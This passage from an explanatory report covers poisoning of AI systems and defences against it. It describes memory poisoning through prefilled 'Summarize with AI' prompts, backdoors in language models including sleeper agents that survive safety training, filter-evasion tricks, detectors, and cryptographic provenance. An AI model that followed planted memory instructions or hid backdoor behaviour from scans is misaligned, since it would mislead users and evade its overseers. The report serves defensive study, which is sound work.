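*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detection method that exploits the attacker's need for planted documents to agree. TRACE calculates which words in each retrieved document most influence the model's answer, and raises an alarm if the same words have a strong influence in several documents. Those words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted, such as "365 days".

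At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks using PoisonedRAG's planted texts and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions. Genuine documents that agree can cause false alarms, and the rate was 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer. TRACE cannot tell whether documents agree because they are true or because one person wrote them all. Because it looks for repetition, it would probably miss a single planted document like ToxicRAG's. RAGuard's filter has the opposite weakness, so a company could reasonably use both.

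An older method, RAGForensics, starts from an answer that someone already doubts and searches for the documents that led to it. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it detected 85% to 99% of the attacks and took longer than TRACE, which detected 95% to 100% at its most sensitive setting.

Links to sources are a simpler way to trace an answer, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues got Copilot to leave them out. The pump maker should therefore have an ordinary program list the passages it gave to the model, with the author and date of each. The list will stay the same even if a planted sentence changes what the model writes. Staff can then reject a refund policy without a statistical test if they see that it came from a customer's email.

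### Memory poisoning through "Summarize with AI" buttons

Many assistants also save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to save a false or biased statement. If the assistant adds its saved memories to every conversation, the attacker does not have to tailor the statement to a particular question for it to be retrieved.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using this method for advertising. Their websites and emails offered a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the text included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries,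 including health and finance. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, wrongly gives the number of companies as more than 50.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the statement, or whether anyone received a biased recommendation as a result. It used a fictional website to show that an assistant could save such an entry, but noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier in Copilot could no longer be reproduced. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

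All the companies were real businesses, one of them a security vendor, and free tools made the buttons easy to add. The assistant stores the company's claim as though the user had asked it to, which makes this different from adjusting a web page to rank higher in search results. A reader who clicks for a summary has not agreed to have the claim stored, and may have forgotten the click by the time the assistant makes a recommendation.

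Other attackers could use the same method to do more harm. Xu and colleagues list three research attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in AI agents' memory to change what the agents later plan or do. If an attacker planted a false bank account for the pump maker in the memory of the factory's assistant, the assistant might suggest that account whenever an invoice arrived.

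Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead and to review and delete saved memories. Companies can search their email for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", though the search would miss requests worded differently. An assistant could protect users better by asking before it saves anything that came from a link or document, and by recording where each memory came from. Being asked often would annoy users, who might start approving memories without reading them. The factory could avoid that by keeping bank details and other payment data out of memory and looking them up in the supplier record each time.

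### Outdated and conflicting documents

An assistant can make the same mistakes without an attacker. Suppose the pump maker allowed refunds for 60 days until last year, and the old policy is still in the folder. That policy is on the right subject and gives a clear answer, so it can meet both conditions as easily as a planted document.

Splitting documents into passages can make this worse. The old policy may begin with a notice that it has expired, but if the time limit is in a later passage, the search may return only that passage. The model then receives "60 days" with no sign that the rule has changed.

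A deleted document can still affect answers for a while, because the assistant searches an index (a stored copy of the passages and their vectors) that the system updates only periodically. In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' tests, Copilot kept using text for 40 seconds to three minutes after it was deleted or edited. A company that rebuilds its index every night could get answers from a withdrawn policy for most of a day.

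Defences that trust what most documents agree on can favour outdated information. If a folder holds one new policy that changes a limit and six documents that repeat the old limit, a consensus filter may remove the new policy as an outlier. Telling the model to prefer documents labelled as newer would solve that problem but help an attacker who labels a false document as an update. The system should instead take each document's date and approval status from its own records, which the document's author cannot edit.

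The pump maker could keep current policies in a separate folder that only a few people can change, and have the assistant answer refund questions from that folder alone. An emailed attachment would then never reach the model for these questions, and neither would last year's policy once someone had removed it and updated the index. Staff would have to handle any questions that no official document covers. For less important subjects, the assistant could search everything and show any conflict it finds, as Copilot did when it presented both sales reports.

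## Finding poisoned examples and poisoned models

A developer can look for signs of poisoning in the data before training, in how the model learns from that data, or in the finished model. All of these checks miss some attacks and reject some clean data or models, and several fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

### Outliers, duplicates and wrong labels

The simplest filters discard the examples that differ most from the rest. Suppose the factory's fraud detector represents each invoice by its amount, its date and a few other numbers. Before training, a program could calculate the average of the invoices labelled "genuine" and discard the 5% that differ most from it. This would remove a crude forgery, but it would also remove an honest invoice for an unusual purchase, such as a new roof.

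Filters of this kind discard clean examples even when nobody has attacked. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean collections from a single source, and 20% of those in a clean mixture from several sources. Filters can also miss poison that reads like ordinary text. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the poisoned examples were normal-looking questions and answers on the right subject. Most configurations of three programs that search for unusual text found none of them, and the best configuration missed more than half.

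Removing duplicates limits an attacker who publishes the same page many times. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the web archive Common Crawl for pages from tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One tool's 179 archived pages contained only 55 different texts, so a duplicate filter would remove most of them. But Poison Fountain, the protest project, generates new text for every request, and all 14 of its archived pages were different.

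The researchers also ran Poison Fountain's output through four published programs for cleaning training data. The table compares this output with real technical documentation and real code.

| Cleaning program | Material | Poison Fountain output kept | Real material kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Text | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| FineWeb | Text | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| DCLM | Text | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| StarCoder2 | Code | 93.6% | 95.0% |

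Mistakes such as broken logic appeared in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code before cleaning and 65.2% after. The cleaning programs check a document's form, not whether it is correct. Two of them removed most of the poisoned text, but only because it resembled technical documentation, which they also remove. For pages from another kind of tool, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share that survived cleaning from 16.4% to 91.9%.

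Language models were poor substitutes for human reviewers. Three people who looked for mistakes in the output agreed with one another at 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Six language models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts.

The factory can check its labels by splitting its invoices into five parts. It trains a model on four of them, compares the model's answers with the labels in the fifth, and repeats this until it has checked every part. A clerk then reviews the invoices where the two differ. This works well for scattered mistakes but can miss a backdoor. If every part contains some poisoned invoices, each model learns the trigger and gives the same false labels. A model trained only on invoices that staff have verified gives a more reliable check.

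### Why rare poison is hard to find

The largest model in the 250-document study learned from 260 billion tokens. Suppose these made up 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that a filter catches all the poison but also flags 1% of clean documents. It then flags about 2.6 million clean documents, and the poisoned share of the flagged pile is

250 / (250 + 2,600,000) ≈ 1 in 10,400

Reading all the flagged documents at half a minute each would take one person about 12 years. The reviewer would come across a poisoned one about every two working weeks, and would have to recognise it. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* likewise warns that if attacks are rare, false alarms from TRACE, its detector for retrieval systems,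 will outnumber real detections unless the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

Low accuracy among the flagged documents matters less if the developer can discard them all unread, which would lose only 1% of the data. The filter would not have to catch every poisoned document. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents, leaving 100, would probably have stopped it. The attacker could respond by planting two and a half times as many.

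Discarding suspicious text is therefore sensible for a huge general collection, but it does more harm where good examples are scarce. A filter that looks for unusual text would probably remove far more than 1% of the documents in a rare language or on an obscure branch of engineering.

### High loss and a trusted set

During training, a developer can track each example's loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the example's label. Models usually learn common patterns before exceptions, so a mislabelled example often has a high loss early on. Some developers discard the examples with the highest loss.

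Loss can fail to reveal poisoned examples once a model has adapted to them, as the spam filter shows. Before the attack, the filter gave a message containing "refinance" an 80% chance of being spam. By the formula given earlier, each spam message with the word had a loss of 0.22 and each legitimate one 1.61. The attacker's 60 messages lowered the chance to 50%, so every message with the word, including the attacker's, had a loss of 0.69.

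A filter trained only on the original messages would still give the poisoned ones a loss of 1.61, but it would give the same loss to the 20 original legitimate messages. If the company discarded every message with that loss, only spam would remain, and the filter would block every message about refinancing.

High loss is even less useful for finding backdoors. When the attacker puts an invented word in ten messages labelled legitimate, the filter soon predicts that label with certainty, so the loss on those messages falls to zero and they look like the best examples in the collection. Some defences therefore look for examples that a model learns suspiciously fast. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) mentions a method that identifies a backdoor early in training and then reverses its effect on the parameters.

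A developer with some trusted data can instead test whether each example improves the model, as Nelson and colleagues did when they trained a small spam filter with and without each new message. Suppose the company trusts its original 100 messages. The poisoned filter has a total loss of 69.3 on them. Removing one poisoned message and retraining lowers the loss to 68.9, while removing one spam message raises it to 69.7. The company can keep removing harmful messages until the loss stops falling, at which point the figure for "refinance" is back at 80%.

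Retraining a large model once for every example would be too slow. Researchers instead estimate each example's effect by calculating how it shifts the model's parameters and whether that shift raises or lowers the loss on the trusted data. But a backdoor example appears harmless if none of the trusted data includes the trigger, for the same reason that ordinary test data does not reveal the backdoor.

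### Attackers who know the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five common filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

| What the filter discards | How the poison got past it |
|---|---|
| Examples far from the average of their class | It stayed just inside the limit |
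| Examples far from that average in the direction that separates the two classes | It stayed just inside the limit |
| Examples that do not fit the main patterns in the data | Many poisoned examples sat in the same few places and became a pattern |
| Examples far from their five nearest neighbours | Poisoned examples were one another's neighbours |
| Examples with high loss | The attacker first chose the faulty model they wanted, then used only examples that it would get right |

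Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues proved that, for simple classifiers with two classes, an attacker can place all the poisoned data at two points without weakening the attack.

The setup favored the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The targets were simple linear classifiers. No one looked at the data, so some of the poisoned examples might have seemed strange to a human reader.

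Defenders can reply that several layers of checks still make an attack harder, and the study partly supports this. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, because the attacks were not designed with filters in mind. Evading one check can also expose an attack to another. Concentrating the poisoned examples in two places defeats the nearest-neighbour filter but creates near-duplicates, which none of the five filters checked for. To pass a duplicate check as well, the attacker would have to spread the examples out without isolating any of them, and might need more of them.

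The attacker mostly needs extra access and information, and little computing power. One of the attacks took only 27 seconds on an ordinary processor to raise the spam classifier's error to 17%.

Developers discard most of the text they collect from the web, so most poison posted there never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a malicious comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of getting in. Getting 250 documents in would therefore take comments on about 190,000 pages, or about 480,000 if the developer added a filter that caught 60% of the poison. Posting that many would be hard for one person but easier with a program that posts comments. Malicious comments passed the quality filters about as often as natural ones, so the low odds come only from the volume of text discarded.

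### Letting separate models vote

Another kind of defence works without having to recognise poison. Suppose the factory divides its past invoices into 50 groups, trains a separate fraud detector on each, and classifies every new invoice by a vote of the 50 detectors. On one invoice, 35 vote "fraudulent" and 15 vote "genuine".

An invoice that an attacker adds to the training data goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Nine added invoices could at worst make the result 26 to 24, which is still "fraudulent". Ten could produce a tie. In general, a lead of more than 2r votes is safe from r added examples, because each changed vote takes one from the leader and gives one to the other side. Levine and Feizi proposed a defence of this type in 2020.

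The attacker must not be able to move other invoices between groups. If a program assigned invoices to groups in order of arrival, one extra invoice near the start would move every later one into a different group and could change all 50 votes. The program can avoid this by choosing each invoice's group from its cryptographic hash, which depends only on that invoice. Altering an existing invoice may then move it to another group, so an alteration counts as two changes.

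The guarantee holds however the poisoned examples are designed, but it covers only the training data that the factory divided. If all 50 detectors started as copies of one downloaded model, a backdoor in that model could change every vote.

Protecting a language model from 250 poisoned documents in this way would take a lead of more than 500 votes. That would require at least 501 models if they all agreed, and more than 1,250 with the same 70% majority as in the invoice example. If 1,250 models shared the 260 billion tokens, each would get about 208 million. By the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, that suits a model with about 10 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of the largest one in the study. Such small models would take little computing to train but would write very poor text. Giving each model 260 billion tokens of its own would take 325 trillion tokens and about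 1,250 times as much computing, and every answer would require running all the models.

A few groups might still help in practice. The guarantee assumes that one poisoned document is enough to corrupt a model, but Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few. With five groups, each model would get only about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who knew the grouping rule could write documents that all fell into three of the groups, but would need about 750 of them. This is an inference from one kind of backdoor, not a guarantee. Each model would also learn from only a fifth of the data. Voting is much more practical for the factory's fraud detector, which is small and quick to train.

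### Patterns in a model's internal activity

A neural network turns each input into a long list of internal numbers before it gives an answer. Two methods from around 2018 use these numbers to find poisoned examples. In both, the developer trains a model on all the examples, including any that are poisoned, and then examines the numbers for one label at a time.

Activation clustering splits the examples with one label into two groups, based on the internal numbers the model computes for each example. Suppose the factory's "genuine" invoices split into a large group and a small one, and every invoice in the small one has the same odd phrase in its reference line. The model has probably learned two ways to classify an invoice as genuine, one of which is a backdoor triggered by that phrase. But the method always produces two groups, even from clean data. The groups might just be domestic and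 foreign suppliers, so someone has to look at the small group before deleting it.

The spectral signature method, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced, finds the direction in which the internal numbers vary most and discards the examples farthest from the average along it. Suppose clean invoices vary by 1 in every direction (their variance, or average squared distance from the mean), and poisoned ones lie d units away in one direction. If p is the poisoned share, the variance in that direction is

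1 + p(1 − p)d²

This is about 4 when 5% of the invoices are poisoned and the distance is 8, so the direction is easy to find. The poisoned invoices have an average squared distance of about 59 from the mean along that direction, compared with about 1 for the clean ones.

With only 0.5% poison, the variance is 1.3. If the difference between domestic and foreign invoices produces a variance of 2 in another direction, the method examines that direction instead and discards legitimate foreign invoices. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 million, the poison adds only about 0.00006 to the variance. Both methods also rely on poison lying far from clean data inside the model. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* warns that attackers can defeat such methods by designing poison that lies close to clean data.

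Language models are harder to check because their answers don't fall into a few labels. Researchers can still look for signs of a trigger in a model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features separated prompts that contained a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger and could use it to choose the features. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. The model's internal activity looked like English until late in its processing, so a defender looking for signs of French before then would have found none.

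### Reconstructing a trigger

A company that downloads a finished model usually has no training data to examine, but it can search the model for a trigger. For each possible answer, a program looks for a short addition that makes the model give that answer to inputs it would normally classify differently. If one phrase makes the model label every fraudulent invoice "genuine" and no phrase of similar length has the opposite effect, the company should be suspicious.

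The program cannot try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² phrases of five tokens. Instead, it starts with a random phrase and repeatedly changes it to make the suspected answer more likely.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three backdoor detectors: PICCOLO, DBS and one that uses only statistics of the model's parameters. They ran the detectors on 140 small language models that classified the sentiment of text. Half of the models had backdoors.

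| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Parameter statistics | 69% | 0% |

When backdoors are rare, most flagged models can also be false alarms. Suppose a public library holds 10,000 such models, 10 of them with backdoors. PICCOLO would find about eight of these and wrongly flag about 400 clean ones, so only about one in 50 flagged models would have a backdoor. The zero in the last row comes from a test with only 70 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

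Yan and colleagues then changed how strongly the models learned from the poisoned examples, which an attacker can do with ordinary training settings. Stronger training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, and so did weaker training. In one case, detection by parameter statistics fell from 100% to 0%.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a larger programme of such tests, called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Analysing parameters was faster but worked much less well on large models. Many detectors became too closely adapted to the models used to develop them. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, which supports layered checks,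 although the gain varied on models the teams had not seen.

TrojAI also found that clean models set off false alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Language models respond to countless harmless phrases, such as "Respond Spanish:", as they would to a trigger, so a search for any phrase with a strong effect will find many of these.

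### Scanning downloaded language models

A scanner from Microsoft avoids much of that search by getting the model to output its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave each model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Models with backdoors often output the poisoned examples they had learned from, including the trigger.

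The scanner collects pieces of text that keep recurring in this output and places each one in front of ordinary questions. If a piece is a trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the answer tends to be more predictable and very different from the one the model gives without it. The scanner ranks the pieces by these signs, then tries the ten highest-ranked on more questions to check whether they change the model's behaviour.

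The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors in models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. However, the scanner reports the phrase it found, so an engineer can check a detection by trying the phrase. A score alone would be harder to check. The phrase often doesn't need to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger can set off the same behaviour. In one family of very small models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

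The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. The method depends partly on knowing the backdoor's behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it needs no such knowledge. They made the final decision using one measure for fixed sentences and another that counted security faults in code. Both measures might miss a backdoor that made the factory's assistant slightly favour one supplier. The LessWrong argument holds in this respect, since a defender has to decide which changes in behaviour count as harmful.

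Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a company can use only through a supplier's service. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

A scan can fail completely when the attacker prepares for it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the trigger from the parameters of small language models, without running them, in all 14 ordinary cases. The method failed on all 16 models where the attacker had adapted to the scan. On eight of those models, the backdoor still worked every time, so evading the scan had not weakened it.

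*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks and incidents, found no publicly confirmed case of a released model learning a backdoor in training. Such backdoors may be very rare, or current scanners may miss them. Either way, a company that scans a popular model and gets an alarm should expect it to be false, and test the suspected trigger before accusing anyone.

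### Removing a backdoor

As with the factory's fine-tuned assistant, the most dependable remedy is to delete the poisoned examples and retrain from a point before they were used. The developer has to know which examples to delete, but missing a few may do no harm, as Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest, since 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. Retraining a large language model from the beginning can be too expensive even for its developer, and is impossible for most companies that downloaded it.

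Further training on clean data takes fewer resources, but its effect on a backdoor is unpredictable. One version of Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 further training steps. A developer therefore cannot safely predict from a backdoor's early decline when it will be gone.

Ordinary safety training may not help at all against backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from "sleeper agent" models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. A model can pass such training by learning to misbehave only when the exact trigger appears.

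Unlearning tries to remove the backdoor itself. If the developer knows the trigger, they can train the model to answer normally when it is present, or disable the internal parts that produce the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* found that switching off certain features suppressed a trigger's effect, but the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so disabling only the best detectors could leave the backdoor working. TrojAI tested several methods of correcting models and called two promising, but concluded that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

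Passing a test after removal does not prove that the backdoor is gone. If the trigger fails in all 300 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1%, and the test covers only the phrases that someone tried. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the harmful behaviour, so a developer should test variations as well as the original. A company that cannot retrain a suspect model can replace it, or limit the damage from any remaining backdoor by restricting what the model may do without a person's approval.

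## Proving where data came from and that it has not been changed

Because tests for poisoning miss some attacks, an organisation also needs to know who supplied its data and whether anyone has changed it since. Cryptographic tools can give strong evidence on both points, but they cannot show that the data was correct when it was supplied.

### The hash of one record

The common SHA-256 method turns any file into a cryptographic hash, a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing €18,400 to €28,400 in an invoice gives a completely different one. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) name two properties that make a hash useful for security: it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash, and hard to find an input that produces a given hash.

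Suppose an accountant at the factory hashes the pump maker's invoice when it arrives and copies the code into a notebook. Six months later she hashes the stored invoice again. If the codes match, the file has not changed. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not what changed or who was responsible. A fraudster may have altered the invoice, or a program may have saved it again in a newer format.

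Keeping the hash in the notebook matters because an attacker who could write to the database could alter the invoice, calculate a new hash and replace any hash stored beside it. But nobody could copy out the hashes of a million invoices by hand.

### A chain of records

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so one code can protect the whole list. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

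| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice for €2,300 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Invoice for €18,400 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Invoice for €960 | a94b | 30f2 |

If someone raises the second invoice to €28,400, the hash of entry 2 changes to, say, 5d08, which no longer matches the a94b in entry 3. The attacker can repair the chain by recalculating every later hash, which a computer could do for a million entries in seconds. But the repair also changes the last hash, 30f2, so the accountant needs only that hash in her notebook to detect a change to any earlier entry.

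Entries made since she last wrote in the notebook have no such protection. If she records the hash every evening, an intruder can alter that day's invoices in the afternoon without detection. Checking a single old invoice in a chain is also awkward, because the checker has to recalculate every link from that invoice to the end.

### A tree of eight records

A Merkle tree shortens this check by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the factory has eight invoices. A program hashes each one to get h1 through h8. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and does the same with the other pairs to get h34, h56 and h78. It combines those four hashes into h1234 and h5678, and then those two into a single top hash.

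The pump maker sent invoice 3 and wants to confirm that the factory's records contain it unaltered. It already has the top hash from a source it trusts. The factory sends it the hashes h4, h12 and h5678.

| Step | The pump maker combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own copy of invoice 3 | h3 |
| 2 | h3 and the supplied h4 | h34 |
| 3 | The supplied h12 and h34 | h1234 |
| 4 | h1234 and the supplied h5678 | The top hash |

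If the result equals the trusted top hash, the invoice is in the records exactly as the pump maker sent it. The factory cannot fake a match by inventing the three hashes, because they would have to produce the top hash, which was fixed beforehand, and nobody knows a practical way to find such values.

Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Three levels cover 2³ = 8 records and 20 levels cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so about 20 hashes are enough to check one record among a million. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. Changing a record also takes little computation, as Gan and Ghodsi point out, because the program recalculates only the hashes on the path from that record to the top.

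The supplied hashes do not directly reveal the other invoices. But if invoice 4 contained little more than a known supplier's name and an amount, the pump maker could find the amount by hashing every plausible one until the result matched h4. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this. The check cannot show that the records are complete, because an invoice that nobody entered does not affect the tree.

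### Where to keep the top hash

A database administrator can usually change the invoices and run the program that builds the hash tree. If the top hash is stored in the same database, the administrator can add €10,000 to an invoice and rebuild the tree in seconds, and the altered records will still pass every check.

The factory should therefore send the top hash every evening to someone whose systems the administrator cannot reach, such as its auditor. Sending it to several people is safer still, but an administrator who kept two versions of the records could give the auditor one top hash and the pump maker another, and the two would notice only if they compared hashes. A public log makes that comparison easier because everyone can consult the same list. Sigstore, a system for signing software, keeps such a log of signatures.

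If the auditor keeps the whole tree as well as the top hash, a program can also find the altered record. It compares the current hash of each half of the records with the stored hash, then does the same for the two quarters within the half that differs, and so on. This takes about 20 steps for a million records. Recovering the correct figure still requires a backup.

### Digital signatures

The pump maker can use a digital signature to show who created or approved a record, which a hash alone does not show. The signature requires a pair of linked keys. The company keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to its customers. To sign an invoice, a program hashes it and uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the invoice and the key.

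If a fraudster intercepts the invoice and changes the bank account, the signature becomes invalid. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this invoice, but that person might have stolen the key. A fraudster can also create a pair of keys under a name that resembles the pump maker's and sign invoices that pass the check if the factory uses the fraudster's public key. To guard against this, the factory can use a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the owner of a key, or confirm the key by telephone. It also has to reject invoice numbers it has already paid, because the signature on last year's invoice is still valid if someone sends it again.

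### Append-only records and outside checks

An append-only database adds corrections as new entries and keeps the old ones. If a clerk corrects €18,400 to €18,900, both figures remain, with a name and time for each. This protects the records from ordinary users, but someone who controls the server may be able to bypass the software and overwrite the disk. An auditor who holds a copy of the top hash would be able to detect that change.

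Permanent records conflict with the need to delete some data, such as a former customer's personal details. The factory can store those details elsewhere and put only a hash of them, calculated with a random number as before, in the ledger. It can then delete the details and the random number without breaking the chain.

Separation of duties, which Clark and Wilson wanted for purchases, also makes sense for the evidence. The database administrator should not hold the signing keys or the only copy of the top hash. The factory could require two employees to sign any change to a supplier's bank account. A dishonest employee could then not make the change alone, but two working together could, as could an intruder with both keys.

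Reconciliation means comparing records with those of another party. Suppose the factory's books show twelve invoices from the pump maker in March and the pump maker's statement shows eleven. Every hash in the factory's system may be correct, and the clerk's signature on the twelfth entry may be valid, but the comparison reveals an invoice the pump maker has no record of sending. The companies would normally compare invoice numbers, dates and amounts. Comparing hashes of their books would work only if the books used an identical format, since "€18,400" and "18400.00" have different hashes. Reconciliation fails if someone at the pump maker is helping the dishonest clerk, or if both companies copied the same mistake.

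### Signed datasets, models and lineage records

The same tools can protect the data and models behind an AI system.

| Tool | What a valid one shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed dataset | The files are the ones the publisher signed | The publisher collected poisoned examples |
| Lineage record | The signer declared these inputs and programs for a step | The signer left out an input |
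| Content credential | A named signer recorded this origin and these edits | The picture shows a staged scene |
| Signed model | The files are the ones the developer signed | The model learned a backdoor in training |
| Supplier attestation | The supplier made a specific claim | The claim is mistaken or a lie |

A dataset or model often consists of many files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends listing the hash of each file in a manifest and signing the list. Someone who needs only one of the files can then check it without downloading the rest. The paper also advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again when they publish it, because an insider could alter it in between. Users should check the model after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it.

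Training programs often mix examples from several suppliers and shuffle them, so an ordinary hash of each supplier's file would no longer match. Gan and Ghodsi solve this by hashing each example separately and keeping a running sum of the hashes for each supplier. The order of the examples does not affect the sum, so it still matches the value the supplier signed.

A lineage record describes one transformation of the data. It contains the hashes of the input and output and identifies the program and settings used. If the factory discovers a false exchange rate, lineage records let it list every payment that used the rate and recalculate only those. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose in *Atlas* that such records be collected automatically inside the training system, with hardware that isolates the work from outsiders, so that a checker can detect missing or out-of-order steps. They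 acknowledge that a producer may declare its inputs falsely. A record that identified a program only by the hash of its file would also not have revealed tampering by fast16, which altered programs only in memory.

Content credentials attach a signed history to a picture or other file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and first spread in photography and journalism. Suppose a customer sends the pump maker a photograph of a cracked pump, with a credential from the camera. The credential can show that the camera took the picture on March 3 and that nobody has edited it since, but it cannot show whose pump it is. A missing credential proves little, because many cameras do not create credentials and many programs remove them.

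Harmless edits such as resizing change a picture's hash and invalidate its signature. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a possible solution, VerITAS, which produces a mathematical proof that a signed picture was only cropped or resized, without revealing the original.

An attestation is a signed claim about a file, for instance that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset or that the model reached a certain test score. In the Coalition for Secure AI's approach, the buyer decides whether to trust the signer and then checks the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, the buyer stops trusting that signer. This gives a well-known company a reason to be careful, but an anonymous uploader can return under another name.

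### What the May 2025 guidance recommends

The guidance from the NSA, CISA and their partners combines most of these tools. The agencies recommend using authoritative sources wherever possible and logging the path each item takes through the system. They also recommend that the organisation digitally sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision, using signature methods that can resist quantum computers.

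For storage, the agencies recommend a signed, append-only database, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". This works only if different parties control the database, the signing keys and the reference hash. A permanently resized or cropped picture should be added as a new entry with a note of the change. The agencies accept that organisations may need to delete old material. Before each training run, developers should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should stop the training and audit the whole database.

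The guidance tells buyers of outside data to check a dataset for false or malicious material before accepting it, and then to sign the version they accept. Publishers of lists of web addresses should attach a hash to every item and periodically download the items again to look for changes. Buyers should also strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. A supplier that never looked for poison could honestly sign this certificate, because it covers only known compromises. The factory would learn more by asking which filters the supplier used and how they performed in tests, which the agencies say suppliers should ideally disclose.

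Pages collected from the open web have no original version to hash. The agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker who had bought one expired domain, but not a group of sites like the Pravda network. Organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it for now, according to the guidance.

Later research casts doubt on one of the agencies' recommendations, which is to add clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. More clean data gave little protection in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and it strengthened a backdoor in those by Clarke and colleagues.

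### Adoption and cost

Some large publishers now sign their models, though the signatures protect only users who check them. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that the chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it has added to its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to bring the same signing standard to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

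Signing was very rare on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, before this standard existed. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. That share may have risen considerably since then.

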